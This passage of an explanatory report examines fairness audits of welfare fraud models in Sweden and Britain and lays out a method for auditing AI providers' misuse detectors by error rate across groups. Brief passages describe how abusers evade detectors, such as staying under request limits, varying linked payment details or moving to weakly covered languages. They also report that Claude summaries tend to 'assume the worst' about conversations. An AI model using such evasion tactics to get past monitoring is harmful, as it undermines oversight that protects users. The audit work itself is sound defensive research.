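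The data don't show what caused the gaps. The agency disclosed neither the code nor the inputs, and the ISF supplied a separate version of the data for each characteristic, so nobody could check whether income or education accounted for the result on foreign background, or how the model treated immigrant women in particular.

### The agency's own fairness test

After the ISF's criticism, the agency designed a test of equal treatment. The first step compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people selected by the model. The group fails if the second share is at least double the first, at most half of it, or more than 30 percentage points away from it. Only a group that fails goes on to the second step, which compares its share of the model's selections with its share of the correct ones. If these differ by more than 10 percentage points, the agency's legal department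 decides whether to use the model anyway.

Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through both steps. Only people with higher education failed the first step, because their share had halved. Every group passed the second. By the agency's standard, the model needed no adjustment.

The limits are very wide. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so their share of the selections could fall almost to 22% before they failed the first step. At that point the model would be selecting about three and a half women for every man. The second step is also lenient. If two groups received the same number of flags, and 60% of one group's flags were correct but only 40% of the other's, each group would be exactly 10 points from the combined rate of 50%, and both would pass.

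More basically, neither step measures how often harmless people are flagged. The invented example passes both steps. The foreign group makes up 50% of applicants and 72% of flags, which is within the limits, and it accounts for 76% of the correct flags, a difference of under 4 points. Yet a harmless member of that group is 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless person outside it. Lighthouse Reports also criticized the agency for skipping the second step for groups that pass the first, and for not testing combinations such as women of foreign background.

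The agency did not dispute the analysis but argued that wrongly selecting some groups more often does not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. This argument is no stronger than the similar one UDK made in Denmark. Lighthouse Reports (2024) found that investigations delayed payments and described parents who could not cover basic expenses. When asked why it had an equal-treatment test if an investigation was not a disadvantage, the agency replied only that it had considered one "appropriate". It also pointed out that its models found more mistakes than random selection. This is a better argument for using some kind of targeting, but it doesn't justify a particular gap between men and women.

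### Withdrawn without a ruling

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cited the Lighthouse Reports article as one reason. The agency answered on September 5 that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no plans to bring it back for this benefit. IMY closed the case on November 18 because the processing it had meant to examine had ended. Its decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), contains no finding on whether the model was lawful.

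According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act. The agency didn't plan to use the model again because employers now supply data on absences from work. It expected this data, along with other information, to be fairly accurate.

Checking claims against employers' records may do more for innocent parents than another adjustment of the model would have. If a parent claims benefit for a day when their employer recorded them at work, the agency has a specific discrepancy to ask about, whereas a risk score can select a parent because people with similar characteristics made mistakes in the past. Employers' records also contain errors, and are less reliable for some jobs than others, so the agency would still need to measure who is wrongly flagged. It has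 not published figures by group newer than those from 2017, which may not describe the model as it was when the agency withdrew it.

### Britain's model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for a repayable advance to cover bills before their first regular payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. It estimates that between nothing and £60 million of that was lost to fraud and error.

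The department uses a model to pick out requests that may be fraudulent. Its transparency record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a supervised classifier trained on the outcomes of past requests. Staff review each request the model rates as high risk and approve or refuse the advance. They aren't told the risk rating or that a model made the referral, and they also receive some randomly chosen requests that the model rated as low risk. These measures are a good safeguard against reviewers trusting the model too readily, but they don't stop reviewers from being more suspicious of one nationality than another.

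The department published its fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), in July 2025. It covers the year from April 2024 and includes one randomly chosen request for anyone who made several. For each group, the department calculated the flag rate (the share of requests the model flagged) and precision (the share of flagged requests that staff then refused, which it counted as correct flags). It divided each figure by that of the largest group in the same category, and called a result "notable" if it fell outside 0.80 to 1.25.

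The assessment gives no false positive rates or absolute figures for precision, so the last column of the table is an illustration. It shows how often each group would receive wrong flags, relative to its comparison group, if 40% of the comparison group's flags were correct.

| Group | Comparison group | Flag rate | Precision | Wrong flags per request, if 40% of comparison flags are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
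| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.44 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 0.96 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.48 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 74.52 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.32 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.25 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

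The 40% assumption hardly matters for non-UK nationals. The model flagged them more than twice as often, and the flags were about equally likely to be correct, so wrong flags must also have been more than twice as common. Because most requests are probably honest, this ratio is a fair approximation of the gap in false positive rates. It is close to the Swedish gap of 2.4 for people of foreign background, though nationality and background are different and the two systems check different benefits.

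The most extreme figure is for people aged 66 and over, who made up only 0.1% of the data. People that age normally receive a pension, and can get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or by moving from an older system of tax credits. The department advised caution because the group is so small. A classifier with few examples of such claimants could easily misjudge them, much as an anomaly detector would, but the department hasn't said whether that is the cause. The figure also implies that the model flagged at most about 2% of people aged 35 to 44, since it can't flag more than 100% of any group.

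### When both figures point the same way

The department treats a result as "good" when a group's flag rate and precision differ from the comparison group's in the same direction. It reasons that a group with more fraudulent requests should receive more flags, and that those flags should more often be correct. By this standard, it was satisfied with the result for claimants under 35, whom the model flagged more often and with higher precision. But harmless people aged 16 to 24 would still be more likely to be flagged than harmless people aged 35 to 44 unless about two thirds or more of the older group's flags were correct.

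The results for couples show a bigger flaw in the standard. The model flagged couples slightly less often than single claimants, and staff were much less likely to refuse them the advance afterward. Both ratios are below 1, so the department rated the outcome as good. But suppose the model flags 100 of every 10,000 requests from single people, and 40 of those flags are correct and 60 are wrong. At the published ratios, it would flag 83 of every 10,000 requests from couples, with about 8 correct and 75 wrong. Couples would receive fewer flags in total but a quarter more wrong ones. They would receive more wrong flags than single people whenever more than about 21% of the flags on single people are correct.

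The department found that the two figures did not agree for claimants over 44 and non-UK nationals. It conceded that for some age groups the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect", and promised to retrain it. But it still concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and that it could reasonably keep using the model in the meantime. Its main reasons were that staff made the final decision, the fraud problem was large and the delay was short. When staff approved a flagged request, the typical claimant received the money one day later than someone whose request had not been flagged.

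A one-day delay is much milder than what some Swedish parents described. But one day is the median, so up to half of those claimants could have waited longer, and the figure leaves out anyone whose honest request was refused. The department records these refusals as correct flags. Refused claimants can appeal or apply again, and the refusal doesn't decide their main claim.

The department also had little information about several groups. Claimants can choose whether to answer questions about ethnicity, sex and other characteristics, and the department required a 70% response rate before using the answers. The rate among people flagged as high risk was too low, so age was the only characteristic protected by British equality law that the department tested. It had good reason to worry that people who answer differ from those who don't, but Amnesty International told members of Parliament that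 the result may be a system that nobody can test for discrimination.

The requests that staff review at random could provide more information. The department uses them to measure the model's performance, and calculated that the model was 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as random selection. Its explanation of this comparison is unclear. It says it combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", but if half of the sample were high-risk, the model could do at most twice as well as the sample, so a figure of 2.9 would be impossible. The department may have meant that it sampled the same fraction of each, or it may have reweighted the results. Either way, with enough low-risk requests from each group, it could estimate false positive rates by age and nationality, as Lighthouse Reports did in Sweden.

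### Different verdicts on the same model

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had already obtained part of this evidence in a redacted copy of the department's February 2024 assessment. In it, the department found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but had no "immediate concerns" about unfair treatment. The redactions concealed which groups fared worse. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, Caroline Selman of the charity accused the department of a "hurt first, fix later" approach.

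The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch wants the department to pause any model with unexplained disparities. Its *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* describes the advances model as "riddled with algorithmic bias" and objects that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. The published figures support the demand for an explanation, but they don't establish that every disparity is bias. The model may find more real fraud in some groups, and fraudsters may give false details that place them in those groups.

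The Public Law Project also questions whether the model's benefits justify its effects. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. That is an average of less than £1.7 million a year, compared with £0.8 billion in annual advances. The department credits its wider set of controls with much larger savings, but those don't depend on this model alone. The department hasn't disclosed what the model cost.

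The department's best defense is that the alternatives also burden people. It once treated groups equally by requiring every claimant to attend an interview before receiving an advance. Asking every applicant for full evidence again would slow payments to many people who now receive them on the same day. But this defense supports targeted checks in general, and it would apply equally to a model that flagged the same number of people with smaller gaps between groups.

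The IMA, a public watchdog that monitors the rights of European citizens living in Britain under the Brexit agreements, reached a more favorable conclusion in August 2026. It had looked into complaints that the model discriminated by nationality, and it announced in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it would take no further action. The department had shown the IMA classified evidence that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in the model, and the IMA was satisfied that the safeguards worked.

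Removing nationality from the inputs does not guarantee equal flag rates, because a benefit claim may contain many other details that differ between British and foreign claimants. Withholding dialect labels did not guarantee equal rates in the experiment with tweets either. The assurance is therefore compatible with the department's finding that the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. The IMA also concluded that the European citizens it protects faced no increased risk of disadvantage. That could be true if the gap mainly affects people from other countries, since the published figure combines all foreign nationals, but the IMA released no numbers that would show this.

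DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), sent to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, concerns an assessment of the model's effectiveness. It is dated July 10, and the committee published it in September. No fairness assessment for 2025–26 appears to be public, so there are no published figures by group for checking whether the promised retraining has narrowed the gaps.

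In October Ben Spencer, a Conservative member of Parliament, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals had been upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The government answered, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no rates, overall or by group. The statement is consistent with the advances model, which refers requests to staff for a decision before payment.

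The department is extending its use of such models. In October 2025 the National Audit Office, the country's public spending auditor, counted one machine-learning model in use and four in development or testing in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). By November 2026 the department was testing a model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department again promised that staff would make every decision. Big Brother Watch expects these reviews to reach more than two million people by the end of the decade. One man who went through a review told the group that the demands for evidence had put him under serious "psychological strain".

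## How to audit a misuse detector's baseline

Lighthouse Reports could estimate error rates in Sweden because the benefits agency had investigated some parents at random and its supervisor released the results. No AI provider appears to have published comparable results for its account monitoring. An audit of such a system can follow a flag from the baseline data to the outcome of an appeal.

### Who is in the baseline

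The auditor first lists where the baseline data came from, which dates it covers, and which languages, countries and types of customer it includes. The auditor should also record whether the company removed banned accounts, since some may have been harmless, and whether the data still includes traffic from resellers the company later detected.

Next, the auditor compares the baseline with current users. Suppose Luganda-language accounts supplied 0.02% of the baseline a year ago and make up 0.2% of accounts today. The tenfold shortfall is a good reason to check early whether the detector flags these users too often, though it doesn't prove that it does. The auditor should also compare activity, not just the number of people, because in a baseline built from individual requests, a developer whose program sends 10,000 requests a day has as much influence as 1,000 people who send ten each.

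For a supervised classifier, the auditor examines the harmless training examples in the same way. Some systems have no such examples. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's detection relies on Claude models that are either fine-tuned for the task or only prompted, meaning given written instructions. A prompted model's baseline comes from those instructions and from Claude's original training. The auditor can record the instructions and the model version, but has to test the model to find out whose normal the baseline reflects.

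### Groups, actions and costs

The auditor should choose the groups to compare before seeing any results, because anyone who chooses them afterward can make a gap appear or disappear. The list should include some combinations of traits, such as age and sex, because disadvantages can compound, as they did in the X-ray study.

An audit also needs clearly defined terms. Google Cloud's *Evaluate model fairness* is written for banks that use its models for detecting money laundering, which are supervised and score customers for risk. It advises banks to specify which customers they are counting and on what date, what makes a customer truly high-risk, and what score counts as a flag. An AI provider could count each account once and record whether the system flagged it at any time during a given month.

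"Harmless" is hard to define because a company's rules can exclude people who do no harm. It may deliberately block a virologist who has done nothing wrong, or ban a student for connecting from a country it doesn't serve. Reviewers can judge separately whether each user did harm and whether they broke the rules. The company can then see how many harmless people its rules affect, as well as how often the detector misapplies them.

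For each type of flag, the auditor also records what the company does next and how that affects a harmless person. Suppose one group receives 1,000 mistaken warnings and another receives 100 mistaken suspensions that last ten days each. The second group loses 1,000 days of access, but a comparison based only on the number of flags would rank the first group as worse off.

### Checking accounts that nobody flagged

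A company that reviews only flagged accounts can calculate its detector's precision, but groups of users can be treated very differently even when precision is the same for each. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Abusive accounts | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Abusive accounts flagged | 900 | 18 | 900 |
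| Harmless accounts flagged | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.53% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 18% | 90% |

The company could find the problem in group C by dividing the wrong flags by the number of accounts, because most accounts are harmless. The same calculation wouldn't reveal the problem in group B, because the company's records list the 82 missed abusers as ordinary customers. The company could find that problem by checking a random sample of 2,000 accounts from B, which should contain about ten abusers. The detector will have flagged only about two of them.

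The same gap in the records can mislead a company about why it has caught so few abusers in a group. Google Cloud says a bank in this position may not be investigating customers in the group enough, or those customers may rarely be risky. The bank can't tell which is true from flagged cases alone. Google Cloud suggests randomizing some investigations, among other remedies.

A review of flagged accounts alone will also miss some of the reviewers' own mistakes. Reviewers who see only flagged accounts may come to expect guilt, especially when they rely on machine translation. Auditors can measure this by mixing in random accounts without saying which are which, much as Britain's benefits department does with its advances. If reviewers find misuse in 3% of unflagged Luganda accounts and 0.1% of unflagged English ones, either the detector is missing a lot of abuse in Luganda or the reviewers are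 misjudging the Luganda accounts. A second review by Luganda speakers would help to settle which.

When abuse is rare, a simple random sample finds too little of it. If one account in 10,000 is abusive, a sample of 10,000 contains one abuser on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. The auditor can instead check one in ten of the accounts that scored just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of the rest. Each abuser found then counts as ten in the estimate if it came from the first group and as 1,000 if it came from the second. This finds more abusers for the same effort, but a single abuser found among the low scorers will change the estimate greatly.

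Random checks also intrude on privacy, because someone has to examine the accounts of people who are under no suspicion. Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio) limits this intrusion by having Claude answer fixed questions about each conversation and releasing only totals and group summaries. However, Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. The summaries also sometimes "assume the worst". An auditor who asked which rule each conversation broke would therefore greatly overestimate missed abuse. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". Even then, someone should read a small subsample directly, under strict access controls, because otherwise nobody can tell whether Claude misjudges some languages more than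 others.

### The same activity in two languages

Users of different languages ask about different things, so a gap in their flag rates may not be due to language. Paired prompts remove that difference by making the same request in two languages. Native speakers write or check each pair. The auditor also adds a misspelled version, as Kim and colleagues did for image filters, to test whether unfamiliar text alone triggers a flag.

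Suppose the auditor runs 500 harmless pairs through the filter, each with an English and a Luganda version. The filter treats both versions the same way in 460 pairs, flags only the Luganda version in 30, and flags only the English version in 10. The test uses only the 40 pairs with different results, because the others don't show which language fares worse. If language made no difference, each of the 40 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen about 0.2% of the time. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference.

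The auditor also needs harmful pairs, to check whether abuse gets through more easily in one language than another. Sabadin and colleagues propose matching each harmful case with a harmless one that has nearly the same wording. One example is a message asking a 13-year-old not to tell their mother about some chats. It may be grooming if an unknown adult sent it, or about a surprise present if an older sibling did. A filter that checks only the message can't distinguish these cases, but a system that monitors accounts might. Sabadin and colleagues knew of no public collection of such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams in any language, so an auditor would have to commission them.

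Auditing account monitoring requires paired accounts as well as paired prompts. The auditor could take a month of harmless activity by an English-speaking pharmacist, have translators put it into Luganda, and keep the timing, volume and payment details the same. Further versions could change only the country or the working hours. Running these on the live service could spoil the test, because a coordination detector is designed to flag groups of accounts with the same prompts and schedule. Feeding the records to an offline copy of the system, one account at a time, alongside ordinary traffic, would be better.

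The results should include the false positive rate and the share of abuse missed for each group. Sabadin and colleagues also recommend reporting how well the system ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, which shows whether a different threshold could help.

### From flag to appeal

A harmless person's experience also depends on what happens after the flag. For each group, the auditor should count how many flagged accounts a person reviewed, how many the company warned, suspended or closed, how many users appealed, how many appeals succeeded, and how long users waited.

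The success rate of appeals can be misleading by itself. Suppose a company wrongly bans 1,000 people in each of two groups. In the first group, 200 appeal and 100 get their accounts back. In the second, where few people can read the English notice, 20 appeal and 10 get their accounts back. Half the appeals succeed in each group, but the company has corrected 10% of its mistakes in the first and 1% in the second.

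To find the remaining mistakes, the auditor has to review some bans that nobody appealed. The counts in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) imply about 11 million of these in the first half of 2026. If reviewers examined 1,000 of them at random and found that 20 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval of 1.3% to 3.1%, or roughly 140,000 to 340,000 wrongful bans. That range is wide, but far narrower than anything outsiders can work out from the published totals. Comparing groups would require a sample like this from each.

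The auditor has to repeat the audit whenever the company refits the baseline, retrains a classifier, rewrites its instructions or moves a threshold. Anthropic's replacement for its cybersecurity classifier, for example, fixed a weakness but flagged more harmless coding. The auditor should keep some test cases the same to compare versions, and add new ones because abusers change their wording and old cases may leak into training data. Sabadin and colleagues recommend keeping all test cases out of training and refreshing them on a schedule.

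### How large a gap chance can produce

Some group will always have the highest error rate, even if the system treats every group alike. Sabadin and colleagues simulated groups that all had a true error rate of 10% and calculated the average gap, in percentage points, between the lowest and highest measured error rates.

| Groups compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
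|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

With ten groups of 100 cases each, chance alone produces an average gap of 9.2 points between the highest and lowest error rates. An auditor who saw rates from 5% to 14% might conclude that the detector was much less accurate for one group, though the gap would be no larger than expected by chance. Adding groups widens the expected gap, because each one is another opportunity for an extreme result. Quadrupling the number of cases in each group only halves the gap.

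A permutation test shows whether an observed gap is larger than chance would usually produce. Suppose the ten groups have 100 errors among their 1,000 cases, with 4 in the best group and 18 in the worst, a gap of 14 points. The auditor shuffles all 1,000 results, splits them into ten new groups of 100 and measures the gap again. Shuffling breaks any connection between group and error, so the gaps that remain are due to chance. After thousands of shuffles, the average gap is the one expected under equal treatment, and the share of shuffles with a gap of at least 14 points is the p-value. Here the average would be about 9 points, only about 5 below the observed gap, and the p-value would be about 5%, which is suggestive but not strong evidence of a real difference.

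The shuffle has to keep connected cases together. A coordination detector might flag the pharmacist and twenty colleagues because of one shared payment card. Counting these flags as 21 independent errors would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Sabadin and colleagues found that another common method, the bootstrap, doesn't work for this purpose. It repeatedly draws new samples from the observed cases and uses the spread of the results as an interval. The gap between the highest and lowest rates can't be negative, so in their simulations the intervals never included zero, even when all the groups had the same true rate. When the true gap was 10 points, intervals that should have included it 95% of the time did so only 64% to 76% of the time.

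They recommend publishing the number of cases and the error rate for each group with a 95% Wilson interval, along with the observed gap, the gap expected by chance and the p-value. For an observed error rate p in n cases, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95%. For the worst group in the example, with 18 errors in 100 cases, it runs from 12% to 27%. The formula also works when there are no errors at all, where simpler formulas give an interval of zero width. If a detector flags none of 1,000 harmless Luganda accounts, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.38%.

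### When flags are rare

Sabadin and colleagues calculated that about 200 cases per group are enough to detect that one group has an error rate of 20% when the others have 10%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800 per group. These sample sizes suit tests with hard prompts, which filters often get wrong. Account monitoring flags a much smaller share of harmless people, so auditing it requires far larger samples.

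Suppose the true false positive rate is 0.1% in one group and 0.2% in another. The usual formula for the number of harmless accounts needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a false difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The two rates contribute 0.000999 and 0.001996, and the squared difference is 0.000001, so n is about 23,500. If the auditor compares nine groups with a tenth and tightens the 5% limit to account for the nine tests, n rises to about 39,000.

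The system has to process 23,500 accounts, but the auditor doesn't have to read them all. The system will wrongly flag only about 24 accounts in one group and 47 in the other. If abuse is rare, reviewers can examine the flagged accounts closely, treat nearly all the others as harmless, and use the random check sample to confirm that this is reasonable. This shortcut would not have worked in Sweden, where a fifth of the applications contained mistakes.

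Many groups will not have 23,500 members. With 3,000 accounts in each group, the audit could reliably distinguish 0.1% from about 0.5%, but not much smaller differences. Combining several months of data helps less than adding the same number of new accounts would, because many accounts will appear in more than one month. For small groups, paired accounts may provide better evidence, since the auditor can create as many as the budget allows. Until it has enough evidence, the company shouldn't treat the lack of a significant gap as proof of equal treatment.

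### Users whose group is unknown

AI companies usually don't know a user's ethnicity, first language or disability. They do know, at least roughly, what language an account uses, where it connects from and how old it is. An auditor can use these as imperfect proxies. A user whose first language isn't English may write to the AI in English and be grouped under "English", and a VPN can make someone in Kampala appear to be in California. Account age doesn't identify a social group, but it identifies people with little history for a personal baseline.

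Errors like these usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the false positive rate is 1% for Ugandans and 0.2% for everyone else. If only 70% of the accounts that the proxy labels Ugandan really are, and 5% of the other accounts belong to Ugandans, the measured rates will be

Labeled Ugandan: 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 0.2% = 0.76%

Labeled other: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.24%

The fivefold gap has shrunk to about threefold. If the auditor knows how accurate the labels are, perhaps from a survey of volunteers, they can solve the two equations for the true rates. But this assumes the detector flags mislabeled people at the same rate as others in their group. If it flags VPN users more often, the Ugandans it flags most may be the ones the proxy labels as American, and the correction will fail.

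Other proxies guess ethnicity from names, or dialect from writing style. They may match the group of interest more closely, but they create a sensitive and possibly wrong record about people who never disclosed the information. It is safer to start with language and country, and to ask volunteers about other characteristics. But there may be too few answers to use, as Britain's benefits department found when it questioned flagged claimants.

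### What EU law allows

EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, political opinions and health. Language, country and account age are not on the list, so a company can usually audit by these under the ordinary rules. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally made an exception for bias testing with special-category data, but only for providers of high-risk AI systems.

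The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) deleted that article and added a broader Article 4a, which has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The new article lets providers (those who develop an AI system) and deployers (those who use one) of any AI system process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to find and correct biases that are likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It applies especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when flags become training labels.

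All of these conditions must be met:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the company applies up-to-date security and privacy measures such as pseudonyms.
- Only authorized people have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
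- The company's records explain why it needed the data and why nothing else would have worked.

A learned misuse detector probably counts as an AI system under the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A fixed limit on requests per day probably doesn't qualify. A company that builds a detector and uses it on its own service may be both provider and deployer.

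The conditions mean that a company should try paired prompts, which are synthetic data, and comparisons by language and country before asking anyone's ethnicity. The deletion rule makes repeated audits harder, although a company could keep totals for each group and collect fresh data for the next round. Because the conditions ban access by other parties, an outside auditor may have to send the company code to run and receive only the totals. It is less clear whether an auditor working under contract for the company counts as another party.

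In a January 2026 opinion summarized by the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies recommended that bias testing under the wider exception remain strictly necessary, clearly limited in scope and subject to strong safeguards. The final text largely follows that advice, and it also states that extending the exception beyond providers of high-risk systems creates no duty to test for bias. Account monitoring does not appear to be on the Act's high-risk list, so under this article a company can lawfully choose not to measure its error rates by group.

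### Who could do the audit

A company's own staff have the easiest access to the data, but they have a reason to prefer reassuring results. Anthropic took a step toward outside scrutiny with the pilot described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of Claude usage, each using about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

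The researchers wrote questions, tested them on a public collection of chats, and received totals and summaries from Anthropic Insights, but never saw the conversations being studied. Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, information that might help people break its rules, confidential information and accuracy, and the researchers were free to publish unflattering results. Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the material in each study. A separate team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

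These terms would suit an audit, but none of the studies examined flags or bans. They covered how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them. An audit would also need a different sample. If one conversation in 2,000 were in Luganda, 250,000 conversations would include only about 125 in Luganda. The auditor would have to draw extra cases from small groups and follow each account from flag to appeal. The pilot instead took separate samples of conversations from fixed periods, and it excluded business customers and developers who use Claude through its programming interface.

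Protecting privacy may conflict with the purpose of the audit. Anthropic Insights drops any group of conversations with too few users, and Anthropic plans to raise that minimum substantially after the Imperial team linked one group to a popular open-source project. A higher minimum would protect users, but it could also hide the small communities that an audit most needs to examine. A table that counts only accounts, flags and reversals for each language reveals much less than a written summary of what people discussed, so it might safely use a lower minimum.

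Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive, which makes it hard to expand. Anthropic also chose partners it already knew and could decline to run another study. A regulator has more leverage. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, so OpenAI has to arrange independent audits and give access to data, but only for ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). An audit limited to search might never examine why OpenAI closed an account.

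The amended AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office appoint independent experts and auditors for the systems it supervises. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents kept under the Act. But if no company has to measure false positives by group, there may be no document that reports them. In a practical arrangement, outsiders would choose the groups, questions and tests, company staff would run the tests on the company's own computers, and a regulator could check that the staff ran them as agreed.

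### Would publishing the results help abusers?

Denmark's benefits agency refused Amnesty's request for its code partly because details would help fraudsters. The concern is reasonable, because an abuser who knows that a detector flags accounts at 500 requests a day will stop at 499, and one who knows which payment details link accounts will vary them.

Most of what the public needs from an audit is less useful to an abuser than the detector's features or threshold. Publishing false positive rates of 0.4% for Luganda and 0.1% for English reveals neither. An abusive lab or reseller with thousands of accounts can also learn by experiment, watching which ones stay open, while the pharmacist can't risk losing a single account. Total secrecy therefore hurts harmless users more than it hurts the most capable abusers, though it may still hold back amateurs.

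Some of the results are riskier to publish. If a company announced that it caught 95% of scams in English and 75% in Luganda, scammers would have a reason to switch to Luganda. Even a false positive rate can reveal a weakness, since an unusually low one may mean that the system barely works in that language, as the tests in romanised Hindi showed. The company could publish false positives and appeals by group, but give detection rates only to the auditor and the regulator until it has fixed the weakness. It shouldn't withhold those rates permanently, because speakers of a poorly protected language are often the victims of the abuse the system misses.

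Anthropic similarly released most of its pilot's findings about misuse but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. When the company assessed the pilot's privacy risks, it assumed that an attacker would know everything about how the research method worked. That assessment concerned identifying users rather than evading detection, so it doesn't show that a misuse detector can be equally open. But the pilot shows that a company can publish a study's method without revealing how its detectors work.

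### From findings to changes

The audit is useful only if its findings lead to changes. For example, if alerts concentrate in certain ZIP codes because of cash-heavy businesses there, Google Cloud suggests using information about the businesses instead of the location. An AI provider could likewise stop scoring a whole country as unusual and look for known resale services there. Google Cloud also suggests moving investigators toward groups that the model handles better, but this might only spread the burden to other harmless people. It advises against deleting a group's records to even out error rates, because this can unpredictably affect a model that uses connections between customers.

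| Audit finding | Possible response |
|---|---|
| A group is much rarer in the baseline than among current users | Add harmless activity from the group, refit the baseline and measure again, since balanced data may not close the gap |
| One feature, such as country or working hours, causes many of a group's wrong flags | Remove the feature or replace it with a more direct sign of abuse |
| A group has more false positives, but the scores still separate abuse from harmless use | Consider a group threshold, after checking how much abuse it would miss and how easily abusers could imitate the group |
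| The scores do not separate abuse from harmless use in a language | Collect harmful and harmless examples from native speakers; until the system improves, have people who know the language review flags before any action |
| The system treats paired prompts differently | Add matched pairs to the training data and test on new pairs written by other people |
| A group has few false positives but the system misses much of the abuse | Improve detection in that group before describing the system as fair to it |
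| Reviewers wrongly confirm flags more often in one group | Hide the flag from reviewers, add reviewers who know the language, and recheck past labels before training on them |
| Wrongly banned members of a group rarely appeal | Translate notices, simplify appeals and review a random sample of unappealed bans |
| A gap is no larger than chance would produce, or the group is too small to judge | Publish the interval, collect more cases or use paired accounts, and prefer actions that are easy to reverse |
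| An update increases one group's false positives | Return to the previous version if it is safe to do so, or replace automatic bans with human review until a fix is ready |
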